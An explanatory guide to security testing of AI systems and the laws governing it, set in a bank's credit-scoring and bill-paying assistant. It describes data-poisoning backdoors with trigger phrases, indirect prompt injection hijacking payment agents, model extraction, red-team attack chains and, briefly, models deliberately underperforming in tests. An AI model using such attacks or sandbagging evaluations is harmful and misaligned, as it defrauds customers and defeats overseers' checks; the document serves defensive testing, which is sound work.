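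The vendor then decides which risks are relevant and considers how likely each one is and how much loss or disruption it would cause. Harm to an organisation counts, so the vendor has to consider a fraudster who costs the bank money. Article 9 does not require this.

After that, the vendor chooses its defences. The draft has five headings for them (prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control) and repeats these for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Suppose a fraud ring tries to slip invented repayment histories into the vendor's training data. The vendor's defences might look like this:

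| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Accept repayment records only from lenders that sign their files |
| Detect | Search for groups of borrowers with nearly identical histories |
| Respond | Stop training and isolate the suspicious records |
| Resolve | Retrain the model on data collected before those records arrived |
| Control | Have staff check large loans to applicants who resemble the suspicious group |

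The last row covers the vendor's measures to contain damage while the system keeps running. Companies often neglect these measures because planning them means assuming that the others have failed.

The draft covers threats to generative models in a separate subclause of about a page at most, which is very little for the part of the product that processes messages from unknown senders. It leaves out conventional cybersecurity, so a vendor could follow the whole draft and still lose its customers' data through a stolen administrator password. It also does not cover capability evaluations.

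### Testing resistance to poisoning

A poisoning test shows how much bad data it takes to change a model and whether the developer's checks would catch that data first. The vendor can plant invented repayment histories in a copy of its training data, all naming the same fictitious employer. It runs its usual checks and trains a new model on whatever gets through. Then it submits applications that name the employer and should be rejected, and counts how many the new model approves.

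The vendor repeats this with, say, 50, 200 and 1,000 planted records. For each number, it reports how many planted records the checks caught, how many of the marked applications the model approved, and how accurate the model was on ordinary applications. An attacker wants accuracy on ordinary applications to stay high, since a drop would make the vendor suspicious.

This test shows how well the vendor's process copes with poison the vendor planted, but not whether someone else has already poisoned the model. To find that out, testers have to examine the finished model, for example by searching for phrases that abruptly change its answers.

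The laboratory also cannot afford to retrain its largest model with every amount of poisoned data, so it has to experiment on small models and assume that the results carry over.

### How few documents can poison a model

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much poisoned training data an attack needs as model size changes. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so under that assumption an attacker would have to poison more documents, and poisoning seemed less practical as models grew.

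The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, a common rule of thumb for the best amount of training data, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

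Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred tokens of gibberish. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers tested each model on 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the answers' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded.

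The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, raising perplexity by more than 200. Training on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

The researchers found the same pattern with other backdoors. In one experiment, they kept training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

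They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The model still refused when the trigger was missing or replaced with a similar-looking phrase. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. The team got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

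The study shows that planting a simple backdoor can be easy, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in early training would survive the safety training that laboratories add later. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Writing gibberish is a crude effect, and Anthropic describes the behaviours in the study as low-stakes. A backdoor that makes an assistant misuse its tools in particular situations might need more documents. The pattern may also not hold in models with far more than 13 billion parameters.

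Even with these limits, the study should change what the bank asks for. The bank will never see the laboratory's training data, and an assurance that only a tiny share of it could be malicious is not worth much. If an attacker has posted 250,000 poisoned documents and the laboratory's filter removes 99.9% of them, 250 will still get through, which was enough in the study. The bank is also unlikely to guess the trigger, because a phrase that is close but wrong has no effect.

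The bank can ask whether the laboratory has planted test documents in its own training runs, how many passed its filters, and whether later training removed their effect. If the laboratory won't answer, the bank has to assume a backdoor is possible and limit what the system can do without human approval.

The fine-tuning results matter for any training the bank does itself. If it fine-tunes a language model on 100,000 of its own case notes, the large number of good notes will not cancel the effect of a few hundred bad ones, and a single dishonest employee could write that many in a year. Souly and colleagues studied only language models, so the number of bad records needed could be very different for a scoring model trained on tables of loans.

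### Testing with different assumptions about the attacker

Adversarial testing looks for inputs that make a finished model fail. The draft standard from CEN and CENELEC has more headings on it than on any other kind of testing. The tester identifies the relevant attacks, designs and runs the tests, and states what they assume the attacker knows.

That last step can change the result completely. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can do little more than send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box attacks are in between. Suppose the vendor takes 1,000 applications that its system rightly refused and has three testers make small changes to each:

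| What the tester has | Attempts per application | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Unlimited | 90 |
| The decisions only | 20 | 25 |
| The decisions only | 1 | 4 |

All three figures describe the same system. A vendor that reported only the last one would be telling the truth but would give the bank far too good an impression of the system.

The right assumption depends on who might attack. An ordinary applicant gets one or two attempts, but a dishonest loan broker who submits thousands of applications a year can learn which answers work. A former employee of the vendor might have a copy of the model. The white-box test is useful even if nobody outside has the weights, because it shows how much of the system's protection depends on keeping them secret. If the laboratory's language model is free to download, the vendor should assume that attackers have practised on it.

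For the part of the product that reads letters, testers hide instructions in the text and count how often the system follows them. The important assumption in this test is what the attacker knows about the system prompt and the filters. A filter that blocks a list of suspicious phrases may stop every attack by a tester who hasn't seen the list, but almost none by one who has. The report should give a success rate for each assumption, along with the number of attempts and some of the inputs that worked.

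### Testing for leaks

A confidentiality test measures how much an outsider can learn from a system's answers. The draft's definition includes finding out whether a particular person's record was in the training data and copying the model by asking it many questions.

To test whether the scoring system reveals who was in its training data, the vendor takes 500 past borrowers whose records were used in training and 500 similar people whose records were not. A tester sees the system's output for all 1,000 and guesses which group each person belongs to. Random guessing would get about 500 right, so a tester who gets 600 right has shown that the output leaks information about who was in the training data.

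The average can hide a serious problem, though. A tester who identifies 20 borrowers with certainty and guesses the rest will get only about 51% right, but those 20 people have lost their privacy. The vendor should also report how many people the tester identified with high confidence.

To test for copying, a tester sends the system thousands of made-up applications, trains a new model on the answers and checks how often the new model agrees with the system. The useful result is the number of queries needed for a good copy, since the vendor can set a query limit below it. A laboratory can test for memorised text by planting unique made-up sentences in its training data and trying to get the model to repeat them.

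The bank cannot run most of these tests, because it does not know whose records the vendor used. But CEN and CENELEC also define "model input theft", unauthorised access to what users put into a system. The bank can test for this by creating two fictitious customers and trying to get one's details while logged in as the other.

### Design flaws and combined attacks

The draft also lists "Model or algorithm exploitation testing". Judging by the definition of a model flaw, this covers weaknesses that come from design choices, programming errors or too few limits on what a model can do. Some of these can be exploited without poisoned data or carefully altered inputs. For example, if the scoring model treats a blank answer about existing debts as a statement that the applicant has none, any applicant could hide debts by leaving the question blank.

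To find such flaws, testers read the design, list its assumptions and try to break each one. They would check what happens with blank fields, impossible dates and repeated applications. They might also test for the "model deserialization attack" defined in the draft, in which malicious code inside a model file runs when software loads the file. They could put a harmless program in the file and see whether it runs. The testers then list the faults they found, with the steps to reproduce them. A success rate would add little, because a flaw like the blank field works every time.

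Composite tests combine several attacks, and red teams choose which attacks to use. For example, the vendor might give a red team two weeks to get loans approved for ten people who do not exist. The team could query the system until it can build a rough copy, then use the copy to find an applicant profile that passes. It could also hide an instruction in the supporting letter so that the summary for the loan officer omits a missing payslip. Testers who tried each step separately might have considered all of them minor.

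The red team's report should describe how the team got in, how long this took, which alarms went off and how staff responded. Red teaming therefore also tests the vendor's measures for detecting and responding to attacks, which the other tests barely cover. But the result depends heavily on who is on the team. If the team fails, the system may be strong or the testers may not have been very good, so red teaming should supplement the more systematic tests.

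### Who can run each test

In this example, the laboratory is the model's developer, the vendor is the system's developer and the bank is the deployer. Each has the access to run part of every test:

| Test | Laboratory | Vendor | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning resistance | Plants test documents in its training data and examines the weights | Does the same with its scoring model, but can only query the language model | Plants false entries in a copy of the customer records it supplies |
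| Adversarial | Attacks the language model with full knowledge | Attacks the scoring model with full knowledge and the language model from outside | Attacks the whole system from outside |
| Confidentiality | Tries to extract training text | Tries to identify past borrowers, copy the scoring model and extract the system prompt | Tries to get one customer's data from another's account |
| Exploitation of the model or algorithm | Checks the language model's design and files | Checks the scoring rules and how the two models work together | Checks the settings and connections it chose |
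| Composite and red-team | Attacks the language model in sample applications | Attacks the finished product in a test environment | Attacks the product connected to copies of its own systems, with its own staff responding |

If the laboratory publishes its weights, the vendor and the bank can also attack the language model with full knowledge, although they still cannot see its training data. The bank's best opportunity is in the last row, because only the bank can find out whether its loan officers would notice an attack.

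The draft is written for the vendor. The vendor depends on its contract with the laboratory for test results or for permission to attack the language model.

### When to test again

The testing clause includes a subclause on "life cycle triggers", the events that should lead to new tests. For the credit-scoring system, a sensible list would be:

| Event | Who is likely to know first | What to test again |
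|---|---|---|
| The vendor adds new loans to the training data | Vendor | Poisoning, adversarial and confidentiality |
| The laboratory changes its language model | Laboratory | Hidden instructions in letters, and combined attacks |
| The bank starts accepting applications through brokers | Bank | Adversarial, assuming many more attempts |
| Researchers publish a new attack | Anyone | Whatever the attack affects |
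| An attacker succeeds | Usually the bank | The same attack and variations on it |

One party often learns of an event that requires the other to repeat a test. For example, when the bank starts working with brokers, the vendor's black-box result for a single attempt no longer describes the likely attacker, even though the vendor's software has not changed. Their contract should therefore require each to notify the other of such events.

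Repeating the whole assessment after every small update would be expensive. The vendor can save money by keeping the attacks that succeeded in earlier rounds and running them automatically on each new version. This will catch old weaknesses that have returned but not new ones, so the vendor still needs to try new attacks after larger changes.

### What the bank receives

The draft has separate headings for recording the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests. Most of this belongs in the technical file, which the bank does not see. The assessment therefore helps the bank only as far as the vendor includes the findings in the instructions for use, which the draft covers in a separate subclause.

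A useful entry would give both the result and the assumptions behind it. For example, the vendor could write that changing one answer altered the decision in four of 1,000 trials, that the attacker had one attempt, and that only the lender's credit team could edit customer records. A bank whose call-centre staff can also edit those records would know that the test did not cover its situation, and could restrict their access or run its own test. If the instructions gave only the 0.4% figure, the bank would have no reason to do either.

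### When a provider can use an alternative

Under Principle 3 in the draft's introduction, a provider can use alternative measures where one of the draft's techniques is "not reasonably attainable", as long as it can justify them in the technical documentation. The draft's definition of a measure includes actions taken to comply with a requirement, so the principle appears to cover tests as well as defences.

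There are good reasons not to require a fixed list of techniques. CEN and CENELEC point out that techniques are still developing and are not equally mature or available for every kind of system. For example, some white-box attacks calculate how a model's output responds to tiny changes in its input. This works well on neural networks but not directly on decision trees, which many lenders use for credit scoring. Nobody has a dependable method for proving that a large language model contains no backdoor. If the standard required such proof, no vendor of these models could honestly claim to conform. A fixed list would also become outdated long before a committee could revise it.

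The weakness is that the provider decides what is reasonably attainable. The vendor of a credit-scoring system assesses its own conformity, so no outsider has to read the justification before release. Two vendors could run very different tests and both claim to follow the standard. Once the standard is harmonised, both could also rely on the presumption of conformity.

Under this principle, a vendor could even benefit from choosing an uncooperative supplier. If one laboratory lets its customers' testers examine its model and another refuses, a vendor that buys from the second can say that white-box testing was not reasonably attainable and run a few thousand queries instead. This will probably cost less and find fewer problems.

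The standard should keep this flexibility but distinguish between techniques that do not exist and techniques that a supplier will not allow. When a supplier refuses, the vendor should have to show that it asked for access and looked for another supplier. The vendor should also list every substitution in the instructions for use. A bank could then see that a vendor had replaced white-box testing because the laboratory refused access, and look for a vendor whose laboratory had agreed.

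## Setting a pass mark: AI agents and prompt injection

The EU AI Act requires providers to set thresholds before they test, but gives no figures. To choose a threshold, a company needs to know how reliable a test result is and how much damage a successful attack would do. This section uses indirect prompt injection against an AI agent to show how to assess both.

An agent is a system in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks, such as searching a mailbox or making a payment. Suppose the bank's customers can connect their email accounts to its assistant, which then finds and pays their bills. A criminal can now reach the assistant by hiding an instruction in an email to a customer.

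### What a count can prove

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. In the bank's earlier test, three of 200 hostile payment references worked, so the rate was 1.5%. Another 200 references might have produced one success or six, so the bank can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3.8%.

A test with no successful attacks does not prove that the success rate is zero. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A result of 0 in 300 is therefore consistent with a rate of 1%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the bank would need 3,000 attempts without a success.

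Sampling error also affects tests that allow many failures, such as China's check of 1,000 answers against a 90% pass mark. If a model scores exactly 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 88% to 92%. A model whose true rate is 89% has about a one-in-six chance of passing. If its developer can draw a new sample after each failure, the chance of passing within three tries is over 40%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 90%, the developer would need a score of about 91.6%.

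None of these margins covers kinds of attack that the testers never tried.

### More than one attempt

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, that chance is about 63%. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so the bank should expect criminals to try many times.

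| True rate per attempt | Chance of success in 10 attempts | Chance of success in 100 attempts | Clean test attempts needed to support the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 30,000 |

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the model always recognises a particular message as an attack, sending it 99 more times will not help, and the formula overstates the attacker's chances. But an attacker who learns from each failure and rewrites the message will do better than the formula predicts.

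Because every customer uses the same assistant, a message that works against one customer will probably work against many others. The bank might see no losses for months and then lose money from hundreds of accounts in an afternoon.

### Old attacks and new ones

The choice of attacks can change a result far more than sampling error does. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an evaluation of agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team used AgentDojo, a public test framework with simulated tools for office work, travel, messaging and banking. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task came across material containing a harmful instruction, and the attack succeeded if the agent completed the harmful task.

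The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model using some of the office tasks, and tested them on other office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target. With a limit of 15%, the model would have passed when tested with the old attacks but failed badly with the new ones.

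CAISI also examined five malicious tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The attacks' average success rate was 57% but varied widely between tasks. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious program, which could let an attacker take further control of the user's computer. The data theft succeeded less often, but CAISI argues that developers should still guard against it because the harm would be severe.

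When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every task had carried a 57% risk and the attempts had been independent, the rate would have risen to practically 100%. A gap like this appears when attacks almost always fail on some tasks and succeed easily on others. The bank therefore has to repeat the attacks in its own tests, because it cannot work out the risk from repeated attacks using a one-attempt average.

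### Public competitions

Competitions expose models to far more attackers than a company could employ. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public challenge on Gray Swan Arena, a website where people attack AI systems for cash prizes. In one successful attack, a user persuaded a medical assistant, over several messages, to look up and disclose another patient's records. This was a direct injection, but it is still a warning for the bank, because the assistant could reach records the user had no right to see.

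A later Gray Swan competition focused on indirect injection. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and hijacked every model at least once. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, and even one with a true hijack rate of 0.01% would probably have failed once or twice.

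The differences between models are more useful. Some were hijacked much more often than others, and the more capable models were not consistently harder to hijack, so the bank can't judge an agent's resistance from its model's general benchmark scores. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but the reverse was not true, so a tester with little time should start with attacks that have worked on robust models.

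The paper on this competition, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), points out that earlier benchmarks for agents did not require attackers to conceal the attack. Concealment matters to a bank because a customer who immediately notices a strange payment can report it while the money may still be recoverable.

### Rates in system cards

Developers publish some attack success rates in system cards, the test reports that accompany a model's release. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's card of February 2026, as reported by the technology news site VentureBeat. The rest come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* of September 2026.

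| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own test | 1 | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own test | 1 | 0.21% |
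| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's test | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's test | 15 | 8.5% |

The two companies used different attacks, so their figures do not show whose model is safer. The Claude results varied greatly with the setting. The model resisted every attack in a coding environment, but attacks usually succeeded eventually when it operated a computer through windows and buttons. Opus 4.6 is no longer Anthropic's latest model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, describes it as an upgrade to Opus 4.8.

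GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks in OpenAI's own test. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and used GPT-Red's evaluations for this test, so the result may be a poor guide to how well Astra resists other methods of attack.

Gray Swan's test, which is more independent, used 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions, covering coding, computer use and other tools. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, a success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt, almost three times the rate in OpenAI's own test. A determined attacker may succeed more often, because the competitions took place before Astra's release and the attackers probably had no chance to adapt their attacks to it. CAISI's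 finding that attacks on weaker models transfer poorly to stronger ones suggests that new attacks aimed at Astra would do better.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect attacks, a rate about 75 times higher. A developer that published only the direct-attack figure would make an email-reading agent look much safer than the indirect-attack figure suggests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages measure results in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

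Google's results also show a large improvement that still leaves a serious risk. SecurityWeek, a security news site, reported that one automated attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, both now old models. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company cannot solve indirect injection once and move on.

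### Two gates for the bank's assistant

The software firm sells the same assistant to many banks, so it needs a test that gives comparable results from one version to the next. The bank needs to know what happens with its own tools and permissions. Their release gates could look like this:

| Part of the gate | Software firm, before selling the assistant | Bank, before customers use it |
|---|---|---|
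| Test | 1,000 standard scenarios in a simulated bank, one attempt each | 300 scenarios in a copy of the bank's own systems, ten attempts each |
| Criterion | At most four successful attacks | At most nine scenarios in which any attempt succeeds |
| Severity rule | Any unauthorised payment or leak of customer data means failure | The same |
| Who signs | Head of security, who can block the sale | Executive responsible for fraud losses, after written advice from the security team |
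| After a failure | Fix the assistant or remove the affected tool, then run all the scenarios again with new attacks | Restrict the assistant's permissions or ask the firm for a fix, then run the whole test again |
| What triggers a re-test | A new model, a change to the instructions, filter or tools, or a newly published attack | A new version from the firm, a new data source or permission, a higher payment limit, or a real attack |

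The firm set its limit at four because, by the statistics above, four successes in 1,000 attempts give a 95% upper bound of about 0.9%. It can therefore reasonably tell its customers that the rate for attacks of this kind is below 1%. The scenarios stay the same for each version, but the firm should have its testers adapt the attacks, given the jump from 11% to 81% that CAISI found.

The bank counts scenarios rather than attempts because ten attempts at one scenario are not independent. If any of the ten succeeds, the bank counts the scenario as lost. The share of scenarios lost therefore estimates how often an attacker with ten tries would succeed, without the formula for independent attempts. Nine lost scenarios out of 300 is 3%, a rate the bank accepts only for lesser harms, such as a misleading email summary or an attempted payment that other software blocks.

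Both gates need a rule against repeating the test until the system passes. The firm and the bank should therefore keep the results of every run and show them all to the person who signs off. The firm should also send the bank the number of attack attempts, the number that succeeded and a list of the permissions its simulated assistant had.

A new model needs a new test even if it is more capable than the old one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI noticed regressions in its GPT-6.2 models' resistance to jailbreaks and adjusted how the models handle high-risk requests. Jailbreaks differ from indirect injections, but a bank has no reason to assume that resistance to injection will improve with every new model.

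### Passing one gate and failing the other

In the firm's simulated bank, the assistant can pay only people the customer has paid before. Three of the 1,000 attacks succeed, and each makes the assistant give a misleading summary of an email. No money moves and no data leaks, so the assistant passes and the head of security approves the sale.

The bank's customers want to pay new plumbers and builders, so the bank also lets the assistant send money to new payees. The bank runs each of its 300 scenarios ten times. Nine of the 3,000 attempts succeed, across six scenarios, and each sends money to an account the testers control. Six scenarios is within the limit of nine, but the assistant fails because the severity rule allows no unauthorised payments.

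The attack success rate was 0.3% in both tests, but a hijacked assistant could do much more harm at the bank than in the firm's simulation. If the bank had relied on the firm's certificate or compared only the two percentages, it would have launched the assistant.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Suppose the firm improves its filter and no attack succeeds in the bank's next test of 300 scenarios. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is still 1%. If criminals targeted 10,000 customers with ten emails each, the bank could not rule out 100 robberies based on this test. The bank would need about 30,000 different scenarios without a successful attack to lower the bound to 0.01%.

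It is cheaper to limit what a hijacked assistant can do. The bank could add the confirmation screen mentioned earlier before any payment to a new payee. It then repeats the test with this change. The assistant attempts an unauthorised payment in seven scenarios, and the payment software holds all seven payments. The assistant passes because seven blocked attempts are within the limit of nine and no money has left an account.

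User approval for actions such as purchases should be enforced outside the model, for example by payment software that holds the money until the user approves. A model instructed to ask for approval can fail to do so, and an attacker may be able to persuade it not to ask. OpenAI tested a confirmation policy of this kind in realistic workplace software, using ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions but not prompt injection. The policy reduced unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol from 38.0% to 7.4%, and by GPT-6 Astra from 6.8% to 4.3%. It did not reduce Astra's rate of data exfiltration, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

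Customers who see a confirmation screen for every bill may start approving payments without reading the details, so the bank should test the screen on volunteers and include some payments they never requested. The screen must also take the payee's name and the amount from the payment system, because a hijacked assistant could describe a transfer to a thief as the electricity bill.

To save customers trouble, the bank can let the assistant pay people they have paid before without confirmation, up to a daily limit. With a limit of €200, 100 hijacked assistants could move at most €20,000 a day, and only to those earlier payees. Payment limits do not prevent data leaks, so the bank could also stop the assistant from sending messages to outsiders and give it access only to the logged-in customer's records.

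Some uses will remain too risky. If the bank wanted an assistant that could empty a savings account in response to an email, without anyone checking, no affordable test would justify launching it.

### Fixed thresholds and judgement

A fixed threshold is hard to relax when a launch date is close. It also lets a buyer compare two products if both companies ran the same test. Without a fixed threshold, the bank's executive might see a rate of 0.3%, notice that the firm had accepted the same figure, and approve the launch.

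But a fixed rate means little unless the attacks are fixed too, and attacks go out of date. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models do so well on them that the results are no longer useful. A legal pass mark based on those tests would now do little to separate safe agents from unsafe ones.

Judging each agent case by case allows for new attacks and differences in what agents can do, but the person judging often works for the company that wants the launch. The best compromise is to decide in advance which outcomes are bad enough to forbid and let experts design the test. For example, a bank could forbid its agent to pay a new payee without the customer's approval, a rule that will still make sense when today's attacks are obsolete. The bank's security team can then decide each year which attacks to try, how many attempts to make and how many lesser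 failures to accept, as long as it writes the figures down before testing begins.

An executive may have good reason to launch with ten lesser failures when the limit was nine. The gate could allow this if the executive records the reason and sets a date by which the bank must fix the problem or withdraw the feature. This exception should not apply to a test in which money left an account.

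## Laws for the most capable models

The EU, California and New York have each passed a law that requires developers to assess their most capable models around the time of release. Under all three laws, the developer largely decides how to test the model and what counts as passing. The assessments focus more on harm the model could help someone do, or could do by itself, than on whether a bank's AI assistant would obey an instruction hidden in an email. Only the EU's law clearly lets an authority keep a model off the market.

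### Who has to comply

The AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from a model's advanced capabilities. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

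By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU's threshold but below California's threshold of 10^26.

California's heaviest duties also apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York originally defined large developers by computing power, but its amended law uses California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue could train a model above every computing threshold and still avoid the strictest state rules.

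The EU's extra rules seldom apply to companies that adapt a model. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. If the bank trained the model above on 10 billion tokens of its own records, it would use less than 0.1% of the original amount.

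### Articles 55 and 53

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document those tests. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The adversarial testing has to target systemic risks, so a provider could concentrate on jailbreaks that get the model to help with weapons and spend little time on hidden instructions to make a payment.

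The article does not set a pass mark or require the evaluation to be finished before release. A provider can show compliance by following an approved code of practice until a harmonised standard exists, or by other means that satisfy the Commission.

Article 53 applies to nearly all general-purpose models and requires two sets of documents. One describes training, testing and evaluation results, and goes to the authorities if they ask for it. The other goes to companies that build AI systems on the model, and must give them a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. Its minimum contents include the model's intended tasks, licence, accepted formats and the origin of its training data, but not test results.

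The rules took effect on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### How the Code of Practice works

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* came out on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns Article 55 into ten commitments. CSET called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

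The Code is voluntary. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Article 55 binds all of them, so a company that refuses to sign has to show compliance another way.

Suppose the laboratory in the bank example has signed and is preparing a new model. It first writes a framework explaining how it will assess and reduce risks, and finalises it at least two weeks before release. It then identifies the risks. Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

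Next, the laboratory evaluates the model. To test its ability to carry out cyberattacks, the laboratory might place it in a copy of a company's network and see how far it gets. The Code requires testers to draw out as much of the model's ability as a likely attacker could, because a model with poor tools or too few attempts will look safer than it is. They must also allow for the possibility that the model deliberately does badly in tests. Finally, they check whether an attacker could get around the laboratory's safeguards.

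The laboratory must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists two exemptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe" to another that has already complied, judged partly by benchmark scores. The other is for a laboratory that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The first exemption spares laboratories from repeating expensive tests on nearly identical models, but a newer version can be worse in ways that benchmarks miss, as the jailbreak regressions in GPT-6.2 showed. The second exemption requires the laboratory to search early and, if it finds nobody, to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

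The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, is working out which external evaluators count as qualified and independent. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office put a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. Evaluators would need relevant expertise and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. A public scoring system would make it harder for a laboratory to say it could not find a suitable evaluator. The AI Office is also considering more access for evaluators, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who get employee-like access to a laboratory's internal models, staff and documents for an extended period.

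### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The Code requires the laboratory to define risk tiers for each of the four risks, based at least on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The laboratory must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail.

For cyberattacks, it might define the tiers like this:

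| Tier | What the model can do | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find known weaknesses in ordinary software | Standard refusal training |
| 2 | Break into a poorly defended network unaided | At most 1% of expert jailbreak attempts succeed |
| 3 | Break into a hardened network unaided | No public release |

If the model reaches tier 2 and 4% of jailbreak attempts succeed, the laboratory can't go ahead. Under the Code, a signatory proceeds with a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must either add safeguards and repeat the assessment, restrict the release or cancel it.

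The Code therefore describes a real release gate, which ETSI's standard does not. However, the laboratory chose the 1% limit itself. Another signatory could choose 10%, but the Code would require it to justify that choice.

### The report to the AI Office

The laboratory then writes a model report covering the test results, the safeguards, any reports from outside evaluators and the reasons for going ahead. The report must also describe foreseeable conditions in which those reasons would no longer hold, such as a new jailbreak technique.

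BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, states that the AI Office must have this report before the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the laboratory to be acting in good faith, the laboratory can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim version with the reasons for release. Officials may therefore first see the detailed evidence three weeks after release.

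Submitting the report on time does not start a waiting period, so the laboratory can release the model the same day without hearing from anyone. In China, a company generally has to wait for a filing number before releasing a model.

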